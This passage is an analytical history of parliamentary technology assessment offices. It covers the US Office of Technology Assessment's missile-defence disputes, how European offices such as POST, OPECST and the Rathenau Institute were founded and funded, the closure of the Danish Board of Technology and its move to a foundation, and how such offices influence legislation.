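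Carter (1984), in *Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space*, judged the prospect of a successful space-based missile defence too remote to guide public expectations or national policy. The study was a background paper with no advisory panel. It cost $29,700, which was $300 below the limit on what the director could spend on his own authority. A Republican and a Democratic senator had asked OTA to publish it in time for a hearing. OTA sent it to the board on a Monday in April 1984, and one of the senators released it the next day. Gibbons read long passages aloud at the hearing on Wednesday, and many people took Carter's view for OTA's official one.

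The Pentagon complained of "numerous errors" and asked OTA to withdraw the paper. Gibbons put the criticisms to three outside reviewers: the physicist Charles Townes, the retired general Glenn Kent and the former Pentagon official William Perry. All three advised him not to withdraw it. Warner called them all unsympathetic to missile defence, although he gave evidence only for Townes. He also accused at least one OTA division of prioritising discrediting the programme over balanced analysis, and Carter of revealing classified information. Kunkle writes that the accusation against Carter did not hold up.

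Warner's strongest arguments were about procedure. OTA's own advisory council told Gibbons it was dissatisfied with the paper and that he should not publish anything similarly flawed. Warner thought OTA's quality controls were generally as good as those of GAO and the Congressional Budget Office, but he wanted the board to approve every publication and the outside panels to be able to veto reports they considered biased.

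The next two reports were full assessments. The House Armed Services and Senate Foreign Relations committees requested the 1985 one, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congressional Study Raises Questions on 'Star Wars'*. That report was more balanced and more hedged than Carter's paper but still offered supporters little hope. OTA warned that each superpower would have a strong incentive to build more offensive weapons unless convinced that these could not overcome the other's defences. In 1988, after almost two years of study, OTA concluded that the system would probably "suffer a catastrophic failure" the first time it was used in war, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Says 'Star Wars' Wouldn't Work*. The main problem was software, because nobody could foresee writing reliable instructions for destroying thousands of warheads at once.

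That year Senator Jesse Helms, a Republican from North Carolina, called OTA's work on missile defence "both pernicious and distorted" and said the office had been obsessed with proving Reagan wrong. The Congressional Research Service pairs his charge with a reply from Rush Holt, a physicist and former Democratic congressman, who said in 2016 that the technology clearly would not work as claimed, "so they said so". Blair also says the dispute was technical. He remembers Carter asking whether the system would work, and the evidence at the time indicated that it would not.

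These replies defend the conclusion, but much of the criticism was about how OTA had reached it. Two later full assessments with outside panels help answer that criticism, since they came to similar conclusions and Carter's personal views can hardly explain that. Warner also objected to the first of those panels, on which he counted about four critics of the programme for every sympathiser. That ratio would show bias if experts at large were evenly divided, but if most of them doubted that the system would work, an even panel would have misrepresented the field.

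OTA's rule against making recommendations gave it little protection in this case. The president had staked his defence policy on the technology, so a finding that it would probably fail sounded like advice to stop. Democrats in Congress used the 1988 report to scale back the programme.

### Germany, France and the Netherlands

European parliaments divide the four powers differently. In Germany, the Karlsruhe research institute supplies the office's head and staff, and the Bundestag controls the agenda. Its parliamentary groups and committees propose topics, and a small panel with one member from each group agrees on which to take up. The research committee then formally commissions the studies. The same panel decides whether a finished report is ready for acceptance, and the Bundestag usually publishes accepted reports as official papers. The analysts are responsible for the scientific content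 and, like OTA's analysts, generally offer options.

Because the panel works by consensus, each party can in effect block a topic. But once a party has agreed to a study, it cannot easily dismiss the report as the work of its opponents. The consensus rule is stricter than OTA's system, in which a committee's chair and senior minority member spoke for the whole committee, although OTA's board also tried to settle disagreements before it met.

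The French office consists of 18 deputies and 18 senators, with no separate body of experts whose neutrality could be questioned. The leadership of either chamber or a parliamentary committee refers a subject to the members, who appoint authors from among themselves, usually one from each chamber. The authors hold hearings with scientists and draft conclusions, which normally include recommendations, and the members vote on whether to publish. Readers know that politicians wrote the report and which parties they belong to. The drawback is that a reader who distrusts those parties has less reason to accept the findings than if independent analysts had written them.

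In the Netherlands, the science minister appoints the Rathenau Institute's board, but the board decides the work programme. Parliament can request studies and comment on the programme, but the board does not need its approval for each topic. The institute publishes in its own name and makes recommendations. Because its task includes stimulating public debate, it can take up a subject before any committee has asked about it. This arrangement comes closest to what Peterson wanted, though legislators may ignore a study on a topic they did not choose.

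### Protection without a constituency

Close control did protect OTA. In 1984 Hatch, then a member of the board, asked the Senate Ethics Committee to investigate whether OTA had disclosed secrets in the missile-defence paper. Stevens, another Republican on the board, had warned Gibbons that such partisan subjects might be "setting the stage for the destruction" of the office. Yet in 1995 both men co-sponsored the Senate amendment to save it. Their board seats had given them years of influence over OTA's work, and perhaps a reason to reform the office rather than abolish it. Republicans also continued to fund OTA while they controlled the Senate from 1981 to 1987, through the worst of the missile-defence dispute.

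When legislators choose the studies, an office takes a narrower view of the future, though how much narrower depends partly on money. Peterson's list threatened the committee chairs because every study on it would have used money they wanted for their own requests. The German office does horizon scanning even though the Bundestag chooses its studies. Scanning is cheap compared with a full assessment, and politicians still choose which subjects to study in depth. Legislators can accept this kind of foresight more easily than a list of studies that would be funded ahead of their own requests.

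In Kunkle's view, OTA had to avoid controversy to earn a reputation for being unbiased, but by doing so it risked "becoming invisible". If it only supplied information, members could ask why the Congressional Research Service should not do the same, but a more assertive role in policy would give the new Republican majority a stronger reason to close it.

Cato Unbound's *The Political Economy of Expertise* (2019) attributes OTA's lack of a constituency to its neutrality and suggests that a less neutral office might have survived with one party's support. This is doubtful, because OTA's likeliest partisan allies were the Democrats, who were in the minority by the time OTA closed. An office aligned with them would have been an even easier target for Republicans and would probably have lost its Republican votes in the House.

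A more impartial report also could not have answered the argument for closing OTA as a symbolic cut. The R Street Institute's *Fact Sheet* quotes the Heritage Foundation as conceding at the time that OTA did "good work and useful work", but arguing that closing it would make other cuts easier.

The Congressional Budget Office also serves both parties and makes no policy recommendations, and it survived. Congress relies on its cost estimates for most major bills, so closing it would have disrupted members' work. Bimber observed that OTA had a less formal and less firmly established role in policymaking than the other support agencies. Members could pass laws without OTA's reports, even if they respected them.

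## How surviving European offices are established and paid for

European parliaments can also pass laws without reading their offices' reports. *Shaping the impact* (Cruz-Castro and Sanz-Menéndez, 2003) compared eight of these offices and found that none had a veto, or even the task of reporting on certain bills before they could pass. Six of the eight still operate as public bodies, as does the Norwegian Board of Technology, which the study left out. None of these seven has a formal role like the one that made the Congressional Budget Office hard to close, so something else must explain why they survived.

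The seven include the European Parliament's office, STOA (Science and Technology Options Assessment), and the Swiss one, TA-SWISS. They differ in who started them, where they sit and who pays:

| Office | Founded | Who started it | Where it sits | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POST (United Kingdom) | 1989 | Backbench MPs and peers | Inside Parliament | Donors until 1993, then Parliament |
| German office | 1990 | Bundestag | Research institute in Karlsruhe | Bundestag, under a renewable contract |
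| OPECST (France) | 1983 | Parliament | Joint body of both chambers | Parliament |
| STOA (European Parliament) | 1985 | A committee of the European Parliament | Parliament's administration | European Parliament |
| Rathenau Institute (Netherlands) | 1986 | Government, at parliamentarians' request | Royal academy of sciences | Government |
| TA-SWISS | 1991 | Government and parliament jointly | National science council at first | Government |
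| Norwegian Board of Technology | 1999 | Government | Independent body | Government |

### POST's private start

POST, the British office, began as a charity because Margaret Thatcher would not let the government pay for it. Ledgerwood (2022), in *Armed with the necessary background of knowledge*, traces the idea to the Parliamentary and Scientific Committee, an association of MPs, peers and scientific organisations. In 1964 the association began looking for ways to get members information from scientists more quickly. It also wanted the House of Commons to have a select committee on science, a permanent group of MPs who investigate what the government does.

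The Commons created the science select committee in 1967 and dropped it in 1979 because it was reorganising its committees so that each would oversee one government department, and there was no department for science. Ledgerwood found no stated Conservative objection to the scrutiny of science that would explain the decision. A committee on education, science and the arts took over the work and held only one major inquiry into science during the 1980s. The Commons brought the science committee back in 1992, after John Major's government had set up an Office of Science and Technology that the committee could oversee.

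With the committee gone, the campaigners concentrated on getting an information office. Sir Ian Lloyd, a Conservative MP, asked Thatcher, the prime minister, in April 1985 whether Parliament should have an equivalent of OTA, and he visited OTA with three colleagues in March 1986. Senior civil servants warned her that such an office "would end up by acquiring its own political imperatives". Thatcher, a former research chemist, liked the idea but refused to fund it. Michael Clark, one of the MPs who went to see her, later told the Commons that she wrote a personal cheque for £100 and told them to raise the rest from industry, universities and other institutions.

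The association set up a charitable trust in early 1988 and collected pledges of £18,700 a year. One MP offered £20 and the Royal Society £2,000. The chemical company ICI and the oil company Esso offered £5,000 each, more than half of the total between them. Physiology News gives the starting money as £100,000, from bodies such as the Leverhulme Trust and the Wellcome Trust, which could be a total for several years or a separate grant. Either way, POST started with very little money. It worked at first from the Royal Academy of Engineering's premises and relied on temporary fellows supported by the research councils.

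Ledgerwood sees POST as an example of Thatcher's belief in letting the market decide. That description doesn't quite fit, since Parliament, the main user, paid nothing at first, and the companies that did pay had an interest in what the office might say about chemicals or oil. But starting with private money had the advantage that ministers who disliked the idea couldn't block it by refusing to fund it. John Biffen, the Leader of the House, feared that debates would be swamped by "technical gobbledegook", and the campaigners went ahead without him.

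In 1991 Lloyd asked for parliamentary money. A questionnaire to MPs and peers brought mostly favourable answers, although some members thought POST duplicated the research service of the Commons Library. The complaint that had followed OTA for two decades did not stop the responsible committee from recommending the funding. Parliament began to pay on 1 April 1993 but kept the office under review until it secured permanent funding in 2001. (EPTA's *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions* gives 1992 and 2000, the years in which the two Houses took the decisions.)

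For its first twelve years, POST had to persuade members that it was worth keeping, whereas OTA had never been required to show ordinary members of Congress what it did for them.

Even after POST became permanent, a Commons finance committee proposed in the early 2010s to cut its spending by £98,000. Research Professional News reported that this was 17 per cent of POST's budget, which implies a budget of about £580,000, and that any cut above 10 per cent would have meant redundancies. After a campaign, the House instead froze the budget until 2015. *Parliament Support Science*, by Adam Afriyie, the chair of POST's board and so not a neutral source, describes prominent scientists and engineers, and many MPs and peers, speaking up for the office. Inflation still reduces the value of a frozen budget, but POST kept its staff. It could turn to organised scientific bodies for support, and learned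 societies had helped to pay for its first years.

POST has also approached MPs individually. EPTA describes how the office used information about constituencies to send MPs the work most relevant to their areas, such as a paper on anaerobic digestion, which turns organic waste into gas. This modest technique makes the office known to new members, which OTA had failed to do by 1995. In *Parliamentary Technology Assessment in Europe* (2013), the Catalan parliament's advisory board on science listed introducing itself to new members after each election among its main challenges.

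The House of Commons is looking for savings again. At a hearing for the House of Commons Finance Committee's *Savings Inquiry* (2025), members asked officials about Parliament's shops, which expected to lose around £20,000, before turning to a capital budget for buildings of more than £175 million a year. Steve Barclay, the chair, asked most of the questions about the shops, then warned against concentrating on "smaller sums that are eye-catching". That focus is a risk for a body of POST's size, because its whole budget is negligible next to the buildings budget but large enough to make a headline.

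### France, Germany and the European Parliament

France created OPECST by law in 1983, and it began work two years later. Cruz-Castro and Sanz-Menéndez link its creation to the demand for more democracy that had helped bring François Mitterrand and the left to power. Legislators would have to vote to abolish it, and some of them sit on it and can take credit for its reports.

This form has not worked everywhere. *TA Practices in Europe* (Ganzevles and van Est, 2012) groups the French body with those of Finland, Greece and Italy, because parliamentarians do most of the organising in all four. Italy's committee was a full member of the EPTA network in 2012, but EPTA no longer lists Italy among its members. In 2003, Cruz-Castro and Sanz-Menéndez had described the Italian and Greek bodies as less active than the others. A committee of busy legislators may fail even if nobody opposes it, because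 its members can lose interest and stop meeting.

In 1985 the European Parliament set up STOA, a unit within its own administration, because one of its powerful standing committees wanted scientific advice. The Parliament is unusual in Europe because its committees discuss legislation at length and largely settle what the full house will decide, and because party discipline is weak. In these respects it resembles the US Congress more than the House of Commons. STOA's survival is therefore a counterexample to any claim that OTA was doomed because it worked for a legislature with many centres of power.

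The Bundestag took longer to decide. The first proposals for an office date from the mid-1970s, and members explicitly rejected one in 1982. The office opened in 1990 under a contract with the research institute in Karlsruhe that still runs it. This gives it weak formal protection, because the Bundestag could end the arrangement by letting the contract lapse, without repealing a law. But a contract also fixes what each side owes for several years, and the institute has other work for its researchers, so a late renewal or a year with less funding need not break up the team.

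The institute's position outside parliament also makes it harder for members to place their own aides in the office, as some did at OTA in the 1970s. The German chapter of *TA Practices in Europe* lists "the right 'distance'" from parliament, continuity, and the rule that the parties decide by consensus among the office's success factors, and it recommends going public, "but carefully". These explanations come from people close to the office, so they are better evidence of how it operates than of why the Bundestag keeps it.

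### Offices that governments pay for

The Dutch government founded a technology assessment organisation in 1986, after parliamentarians had asked for better advice. It later became the Rathenau Institute. In 1991 the Swiss government and parliament jointly set up TA-SWISS and attached it to the national science council. Norway established an independent institution in 1999 that has its own board and secretariat.

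Cruz-Castro and Sanz-Menéndez write that a ministry, usually the one for science, supervised the core funding of every office in their study except POST and STOA. This describes the Dutch and Swiss cases, but it is hard to reconcile with their statement that the French and German parliaments funded their own offices. When a ministry funds an office, legislators who want to show restraint by cutting their own spending, as the Republicans did in 1995, cannot do so by cutting that office. But the office then depends on a minister who is not its main client and may prefer to spend the money on something else. The Danish board lost its public funding under this arrangement.

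The Rathenau Institute has given the government more reasons to fund it. In 2004 it opened a second department to study how the Dutch science system works, and over the years it has moved from research reports towards debate with interest groups and the public. Ganzevles and van Est, who work at the institute, found that demand from outside parliament had already helped some offices diversify their funding. POST is a small example, since EPTA reported that its number of sponsored fellows was growing when it expected no more permanent staff. Outside money makes an office less dependent on one budget decision, but each new client expects something in return, and parliament may begin to doubt whether the office still serves it.

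### A trade-off between access and allies

Cruz-Castro and Sanz-Menéndez offer the most developed theory of how these bodies survive. They observe that legislators already have more information than they can use, much of it from ministries and lobbies. An office's report has particular value because parliament asked for it and had a say in when and how the office produced it. Members can call it their own and use it to justify a decision as well as to make one. Cruz-Castro and Sanz-Menéndez call this quality "owner identity".

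European technology assessment offices can be divided into two models, instrumental and discursive. Instrumental offices, which include POST, STOA, OPECST, the German office and the Flemish institute, work only or mainly for parliament. Discursive offices, which include the Dutch, Swiss and Danish bodies, are also tasked with stimulating public debate and may advise the government.

An instrumental office has good access to legislators because they regard its work as theirs. It has to stay loyal to keep their trust, which limits its freedom to take up unwelcome subjects or look for allies outside parliament. A discursive office answers to several bodies, so none of them controls it completely, and it can build support among scientists, interest groups and the public. But legislators are less inclined to see its reports as their own, so it may become one more independent institute on the national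 budget that nobody in parliament would miss.

The tactics that help these offices survive tend to reduce their direct effect on policy. An office that presses for a particular outcome risks punishment when the majority changes. Work such as running a documentation service is safer but has less effect.

Cruz-Castro and Sanz-Menéndez also use the theory to predict that, where the executive dominates parliament, offices will do best if they have allies outside parliament. They consider discursive offices better placed to find such allies, but events since 2003 give this little support. One of the three discursive offices in their study has lost its public status, as has one of the five instrumental ones. These numbers are so small that a single different decision would reverse the ranking. The Flemish institute is also hard to classify, because it worked mainly for parliament but had a duty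 to promote public debate.

Ganzevles and van Est classify the offices more finely, into five models, by how far parliament, government, science and society take part in running them. Their scheme puts OTA in the same class as the British, German, Catalan and European Parliament offices, which are all run jointly by parliament and scientists. The classification is useful for its intended purpose of helping countries choose a model, but it cannot explain why OTA closed while several offices of the same basic type survived.

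*Parliamentary Technology Assessment Institutions and Practices* (Nentwich, 2016) compares 15 members of the EPTA network on still more points, including legal status, type of financing, staff and budget, and so gives a much fuller description of how the offices work. But because it covers only offices that were members in 2016, it leaves out the Flemish institute, which had already closed. Examining only the surviving offices cannot show why others closed.

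### Design, politics and cost

Legal form does not appear to explain why the European offices survived, because those with the firmest legal basis have mostly done worse. OTA had an act of Congress, the Danish board an act of 1995 and the Flemish institute a parliamentary decree of 2000, and all three lost their funding or their public status. Of the offices with a founding act of their own, only the French one continues as its legislature designed it. The German office operates under a contract, and POST secured its place through decisions of the two Houses.

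This is probably because offices with a statute tend to be separate organisations, which, like OTA, are easy to single out for cuts. POST and STOA sit within much larger parliamentary administrations. The pattern does not mean that a statute is itself harmful.

Parliamentary government may help explain why Europe as a whole differs from the United States, but it cannot explain why the Danish and Flemish offices closed and others did not, because those two worked under it as well. In most of Europe the government leads a majority in parliament, so an office that strengthens parliament needs the government's consent. Cruz-Castro and Sanz-Menéndez argue that founding one was therefore possible only with broad agreement, except in Denmark, where the opposition outvoted a minority government. A party gains little by abolishing an office that all the main parties have accepted. European parliaments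 also have less power than Congress and gave their offices far fewer resources, so the offices were less able to make trouble.

Sharing power among several parties does not guarantee an office's survival either, even though each party can block the others. Cruz-Castro and Sanz-Menéndez describe minority or multi-party governments as usual in Denmark, Flanders, the Netherlands and Switzerland, and stable majorities as more common in Britain and Germany. Both of the offices that lost their public status were in the first group, while the British and German offices survived. Two cases are too few to establish that coalitions are dangerous.

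Shifts in power between left and right explain only part of the British case. According to the same authors, POST and the German office grew stronger under left-wing majorities. But POST received its first parliamentary money under a Conservative government, after a campaign led by a Conservative, and another Conservative chaired its board when the House dropped the proposed cut. Support from both left and right seems to have mattered more than having allies in power at a given moment.

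The standard advice to such offices includes keeping costs low. Tyler and Akerlof, in *Three secrets of survival in science advice* (2019), urge them to be "impartial, humble and good value". Closing an office with a budget of about £580,000 would have saved less than closing OTA, which had a budget of $22 million. But all the offices that Cruz-Castro and Sanz-Menéndez studied had modest means, including the two that later lost their public status. The symbolic value of closing an agency, which mattered in OTA's case, depends only loosely on its budget. A small budget also means fewer employees, contractors and users who would object to a closure, and a cut that a large agency could absorb would leave a small one without its staff.

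At most, an office's design changes what opponents have to do to close it. Opponents of OPECST would have to persuade legislators to repeal a law and give up their own seats on it. Opponents of the German office would have to wait for its contract to run out and then overcome parties used to deciding by consensus. A minister who funds an institute can close it much faster. These differences could decide a close case, as the conference committee's rules did for OTA in 1995, but they have little effect when nobody wants to close the office or when nearly everyone does.

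### What so few cases can show

Seven survivors and three closures are too few to separate causes that usually occur together. Small offices tend to be in parliamentary systems, for example, and offices inside parliament tend to do little public work. Cruz-Castro and Sanz-Menéndez acknowledge that they had few cases and call their conclusions hypotheses. They also point out that most earlier studies looked only at countries that had set up an office. That approach leaves out Spain, where a 1989 proposal lapsed when early elections replaced its sponsors. It also leaves out bodies outside national parliaments, such as the technology assessment centre in the German state of Baden-Württemberg, which lost its government funding in 2003.

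Much of the evidence also comes from people with a stake in the offices. Cruz-Castro and Sanz-Menéndez sent their questionnaire to the offices' directors. The institutions supplied the chapters of *Parliamentary Technology Assessment in Europe*, and staff of the Rathenau Institute edited *TA Practices in Europe*. These people know the history best, but they are more likely to credit an office's survival to trust and good work than to its having gone unnoticed.

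A comparison like this can still show that a founding act, parliamentary government or low cost does not guarantee survival, but it cannot measure how much each of them helps.

Following one office through a threat is more informative than counting survivors, because much of the office's setting stays the same while the decision is being made. Between the proposal to cut POST and the decision to freeze its budget, scientists, MPs and peers objected, while POST's legal form, size and parliament did not change. This is still a single case, and the sum at stake was small enough for the House to give way easily.

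## How the Danish and Flemish offices lost their public status

Scientists and politicians also defended the Danish Board of Technology when it lost its grant in November 2011, but the Danish parliament (Folketinget) abolished it in June 2012. Parliament had created a temporary board in 1986 and a permanent one in 1995. The 1995 act, reprinted in the repeal bill (Folketinget, *Forslag til Lov om ophævelse af lov om Teknologirådet*, 2012), required the board to follow technological development, assess its consequences, and report the results to parliament, other decision-makers and the public. The board was to favour methods that directly involved ordinary citizens. The best known of these was the consensus conference, in which a small panel of lay people questions experts and then writes joint conclusions.

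The research minister appointed the board's eleven governors but could freely choose only four. Unions, employers, local authorities, research councils and other bodies nominated the rest. The governors set the agenda, and parliament and the government could only suggest topics. Members of parliament could not be governors. Like OTA, the board had a permanent legal basis but depended on yearly funding, which came from the finance act.

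### A deal on research money

On 15 November 2011 all eight Danish parties in parliament, from the far left to the nationalist right, agreed on how to divide the research reserve, a pool of state money for research. They wanted to keep public research spending at 1 per cent of national income or more, and they raised the reserve for 2012 by DKK 300 million to DKK 986 million. Part of the increase came from ending the board's grant. The eight parties held 175 of the 179 seats, and members from Greenland and the Faroe Islands held the other four.

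The board's grant in 2011 was DKK 10.5 million, about €1.4 million. The government expected to save about DKK 10 million a year, after spending DKK 4.5 million in 2012 on winding the board up. The annual saving was about 1 per cent of the research reserve, similar to OTA's share of Congress's own budget. Folketinget's *Bilag 12*, in which the research ministry later listed all the councils and committees it had closed, attributes DKK 10.0 million of the DKK 11.3 million saved to the board. It also puts the 2014 cost of a newly created Committee for Quality and Relevance at DKK 10.4 million, so the ministry could evidently fund a body of similar cost when it wanted one.

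Morten Østergaard, the research minister, explained the closure to a parliamentary committee in Ministeriet for Forskning, Innovation og Videregående Uddannelser's *Svar på L 79* (2012). He said the parties had wanted more money for research and had to set hard priorities, and that the closure was no criticism of the board's work. There is little reason to doubt him. In Folketinget's *Betænkning over Forslag til lov om ophævelse af lov om Teknologirådet* (2012), the committee praised the board's independence and fresh thinking, but recommended passing the repeal unchanged. Packard had similarly praised OTA while arguing for its abolition.

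The negotiators may not all have known they were closing the board. *Nedlæggelse af Teknologirådet* (Klüver, 2011), a letter that the board's director and its two chairs sent the day after the deal, passed on a rumour that the negotiators had heard the board would lose only its basic grant and that parliament would have money to buy its services. Klüver called this version uncertain, and the ministry had just told him to expect a repeal bill.

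In its reply to the consultation on the bill, *Høringssvar vedr. udkast til lovforslag* (Teknologirådet, 2011), the board pointed out that the parties had agreed only to end its grant. It argued that parliament could leave the act in force while the board got through 2012 on the winding-up money and its outside projects. In the meantime, international experts could evaluate the board, as it had asked in both 2010 and 2011, and parliament could find a new grant for 2013. The ministry instead treated repeal as a consequence of the deal. The board's plan might only have postponed the end, since Congress had left OTA in the same position, with a law and no money, and never funded it again.

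### Protests from abroad

On 18 November eleven directors and officials of other assessment offices wrote to the Danish parliament through EPTA (2011). They called the board a leader in public participation and noted that it was running a €5.4 million EU project to help other countries set up similar offices. Burchardt (2011) wrote the same day in her role as chair of the Bundestag's research committee (*Planned Closure of the Danish Board of Technology*). Her letter repeats whole passages of the directors' letter, so it is hardly a separate judgement. In December Burchardt, Feist and colleagues (2011) wrote on behalf of all the German parliamentary groups to ask for an evaluation (*Statement for the parliamentary hearing on the possible closure*).

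The Danish closure drew protests too. A list compiled by Folketinget (2012) includes a statement by 123 university employees and one from the environmental group NOAH, whose spokesman found it ironic that parliament was closing a body for involving citizens without involving anyone. The official consultation received 111 replies, according to a later report by Folketinget. One supported the closure, and 100, about half of them from abroad, wanted someone to carry on the board's tasks.

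None of this saved the public body, but it may have helped the board continue in another form. Around the turn of the year, the board saw little sign that anyone in the ministry was working to keep it going. By March, Østergaard was backing a private foundation, and he cited the consultation replies as a reason to think it would find customers.

### Admired abroad, expendable at home

The foreign admirers had no say in the Danish budget. They also had their own interest in keeping the office open, since closing a model office could lead other parliaments to question theirs.

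The Danish board had fewer users than its reputation suggests. EPTA's profile of the board attributes a falling demand for independent assessments to ten years of "block politics", a sharp divide between left and right. It also reports a remarkable drop in requests for parliamentary hearings over the last five of those years. Both sides signed the deal, so this cannot mean that one side attacked the board. But the divide may explain why neither side expected to miss it, since a party that already knows how it will vote has little use for an account that its opponents would also accept.

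The rule that kept members of parliament off the board protected the office's independence, but it also meant that no member lost a seat or influence when the office closed. Hatch and Stevens, by contrast, sat on OTA's governing board, which may have given them a reason to defend OTA.

Horst (2014), in *On the weakness of strong ties*, asks why the Danish public did not actively support a body that had worked with citizens for 25 years. She suggests that this might be an unintended result of the board's success in establishing itself as an institution. This is plausible, since people seldom campaign for something they take to be a permanent part of the state. But citizens also had very little time, because the parties had struck their deal before the protests began. Anyone who wanted to save the board then had to persuade at least one party to reopen an agreement that they all liked.

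The deal also set the board's interests against those of its most likely allies. The money was going to research, so universities and research councils stood to gain slightly from the closure. POST, by contrast, had been able to call on organised science when the Commons proposed to cut its budget. Many Danish researchers still objected, but 114 of the 123 university employees who signed the statement worked at one university, Roskilde.

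### Living on projects

The board founded its successor, the Danish Board of Technology Foundation, in April 2012. According to Folketinget's *Aktstykke nr. 65*, a request for the finance committee's approval, DKK 0.3 million of the last grant was to serve as the foundation's founding capital. The foundation would take over the board's projects, most of its lease and its obligations to staff. The transfer took place on 20 June 2012, the day the repeal came into force. The state also helped fund the foundation in 2012 and 2013, when it was expected to run at a loss.

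The board already earned outside income before 2012. Its grant was nominally no higher in 2011 than in 1995, mainly because of a large cut in 2001, and it had made up for this with commissioned work. In 2011 it signed EU contracts worth DKK 13 million, which it cited as evidence that the closure would cost Denmark more than it saved. That argument was weaker than it looked, because the contracts paid for work rather than adding to the state's funds, and a foundation could go on winning them. From 2012, project income had to cover everything, including rent and administration, instead of supplementing a grant.

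EPTA reported an expected turnover of around DKK 9 million a year. The foundation has done much better than that, according to figures that the business directory companydata.dk takes from its annual reports:

| Year | Revenue (DKK million) | Result (DKK million) | Equity (DKK million) | Employees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 10.6 | −0.3 | 1.9 | not given |
| 2017 | 12.6 | 0.2 | 1.3 | 17 |
| 2020 | 20.9 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 28 |
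| 2023 | 42.7 | 0.3 | 4.4 | 53 |
| 2024 | 37.0 | −1.6 | 2.8 | 45 |
| 2025 | 33.7 | −0.6 | 0.9 | 41 |

In 2023 the foundation's revenue was four times the grant it had lost, before adjusting for inflation. Part of that year's increase came from a merger with DeltagerDanmark, an organisation that runs citizen participation projects for municipalities and others. Revenue has since fallen by a fifth, and equity at the end of 2025 equalled about nine days' revenue. The foundation has to keep winning contracts all year with almost nothing in reserve, whereas a publicly funded office has to survive one budget decision a year.

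Commissioned work also raises the question of who controls the results. The foundation planned clear rules to keep projects independent of the clients who pay for them, and was prepared to put some lines of business into separate companies. In 2012 its governing board had seven seats, none of them reserved for clients, according to EPTA's description from that time. But the foundation also has a wider assembly of representatives from organisations, companies and political life, and under its rules it asks them to help find funding (Fonden Teknologirådet, 2013). This assembly elects some members of the governing board, so people who help bring in clients also help choose the board that must keep projects independent of those clients.

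Even strict rules of this kind protect only the findings, not the choice of subject. Under the act, the governors invited ideas every year from parliament, the government, organisations and individuals, and used the grant to start whichever projects they thought best. The board told the ministry that choosing its own projects made it independent of interested parties, and it asked parliament to concentrate on whether to keep that freedom. The foundation can still propose a subject, but it must find someone to pay for the work. It is therefore unlikely to study a technology that no ministry, company or charity wants examined.

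The foundation's work has broadened accordingly. In 2012 it already expected to apply its methods to problems in which technology played a smaller part. It changed its name to Democracy X in February 2024, and its statutory purpose is now research, dialogue and advice on social matters, including the use of knowledge and technology. Its recent work includes citizen panels for the European Commission, and companydata.dk lists a successful tender for management consultancy. Some of this work is still technology assessment, but that is no longer the organisation's main purpose.

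Its tie to parliament has also loosened. In Folketinget's *Beretning om en midlertidig ramme for et samarbejde med Fonden Teknologirådet* (2012), the research committee wanted the foundation to stay in the EPTA network, which required some relation to parliament, so it recommended appointing two members of parliament to the assembly of representatives until the end of 2013. A committee that wanted the foundation's help with a study or hearing would have to apply for the money each time. EPTA's *Denmark* lists Democracy X as an associate since 2017 and says its projects often engage with Danish parliamentarians. These parliamentarians take part in particular projects, but the duty to advise parliament and report to it every year ended with the act.

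### The Flemish institute

The head of the Flemish Parliament's own office, the Institute Society and Technology, signed the directors' letter of November 2011 protesting against the Danish closure. His own institute closed around 2012. It had worked mainly for Flemish legislators, so they had more reason to regard its work as their own than Danish members did with a board they were legally barred from sitting on. Its closure therefore makes it doubtful that closer ties to parliament would have been enough to save the Danish board. But it cannot be counted as a second example of the Danish mechanism, because the closure alone does not show whether Flemish legislators needed the money, disliked the work or had stopped using it.

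### What the founding laws were worth

The Danish act slowed the closure but did not prevent it. The government needed a bill, a consultation and a committee stage to abolish the board, and seven months passed between the deal and the repeal. The board used the time to draft statutes, register a foundation and arrange for the foundation to take over the board's staff and contracts. OTA had just over three months between the first House votes and its closing date. It also worked only for Congress, so it had no paying clients to take to a successor.

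Congress could revive OTA without a new founding law, but it would have to build a staff from nothing. The Danish parliament would need a new act to recreate a public board, but people with experience from the old board still work in Copenhagen, and parliament could hire them without an act. Østergaard told the committee in 2012 that he saw no grounds for giving the foundation a special status himself, but that parliament was free to give it a special role, for instance through a framework agreement. Such an agreement would resemble the German office's contract.

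## How influence on legislation arises and how it is measured

An office whose reports change laws should be harder to close than one whose reports nobody uses. This is difficult to test because legislators draw on many sources and seldom record which ones mattered. In 1979, a Senate subcommittee heard opposing views of OTA's usefulness, and both sides could probably have found examples. According to the Congressional Research Service, Jim Sasser passed on his colleagues' accusation that most OTA studies ended up "in the warehouse gathering dust". Morris Udall, who chaired OTA's governing board, told the subcommittee that the office's usefulness was clear.

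### From request to vote

OTA's influence on a law usually began with a committee's request for a study. Analysts worked on the study and briefed the committee's staff, who drafted or amended a bill, and members voted on it. Few members read the reports themselves. Peter Blair, the former OTA manager, told Statecraft that the office condensed its findings into one-page "Senator-sized summaries". Most of the staff interviewed for OTA's *Policy Analysis at OTA* (1993), an internal review, said they had time to read only the summary of a report, although people drafting a bill looked up details in the rest. A finding therefore passed through several people before the vote, and any of them could leave it out.

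OTA reports often failed to influence legislation because they came too late, sometimes because the committee itself had been slow to request them. Even so, the review team knew of several laws that reflected OTA's work despite passing about five years after the report.

Many OTA reports also gave little help in turning findings into bill text. Someone drafting a bill needs to know what each option would cost and whether it would work. The review team found that about eight of the 18 reports it examined had little or no analysis of the options they listed. OTA's programme managers had chosen the 18, so the typical report was probably no better. Project directors had most often developed options by brainstorming with their staff or by "sitting and thinking". The team was also surprised to find explicit or implicit recommendations in seven reports, which contradicts Blair's recollection that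 OTA stopped making recommendations after its first assessment.

Committees may sometimes have requested reports without a law in mind. Lewallen (2023), in *Expertise for emerging technology*, examined every report that OTA published from 1974 to 1995. Almost every committee had requested at least one, but a few in each chamber accounted for most of them, and these tended to have less prestige among members. The requests were not directly related to the committees' immediate legislative efforts. Lewallen argues that a report also had symbolic value, because it signaled that the committee's leaders were important enough to be kept informed. If he is right, some reports had served the requester's purpose as soon as they were published.

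### Acid rain

OTA's work on acid rain, by contrast, was closely tied to pending bills. The office published a technical analysis in July 1982 and a fuller report in 1984. In the 1984 report, OTA said that it had testified extensively and written memoranda for the committees that had requested the work. It could forecast with reasonable accuracy what it would cost to control the pollution and, for each of the many pending bills, who would pay. It could not yet accurately evaluate the damage from the pollution, so members had a less reliable estimate of the benefits of controlling it.

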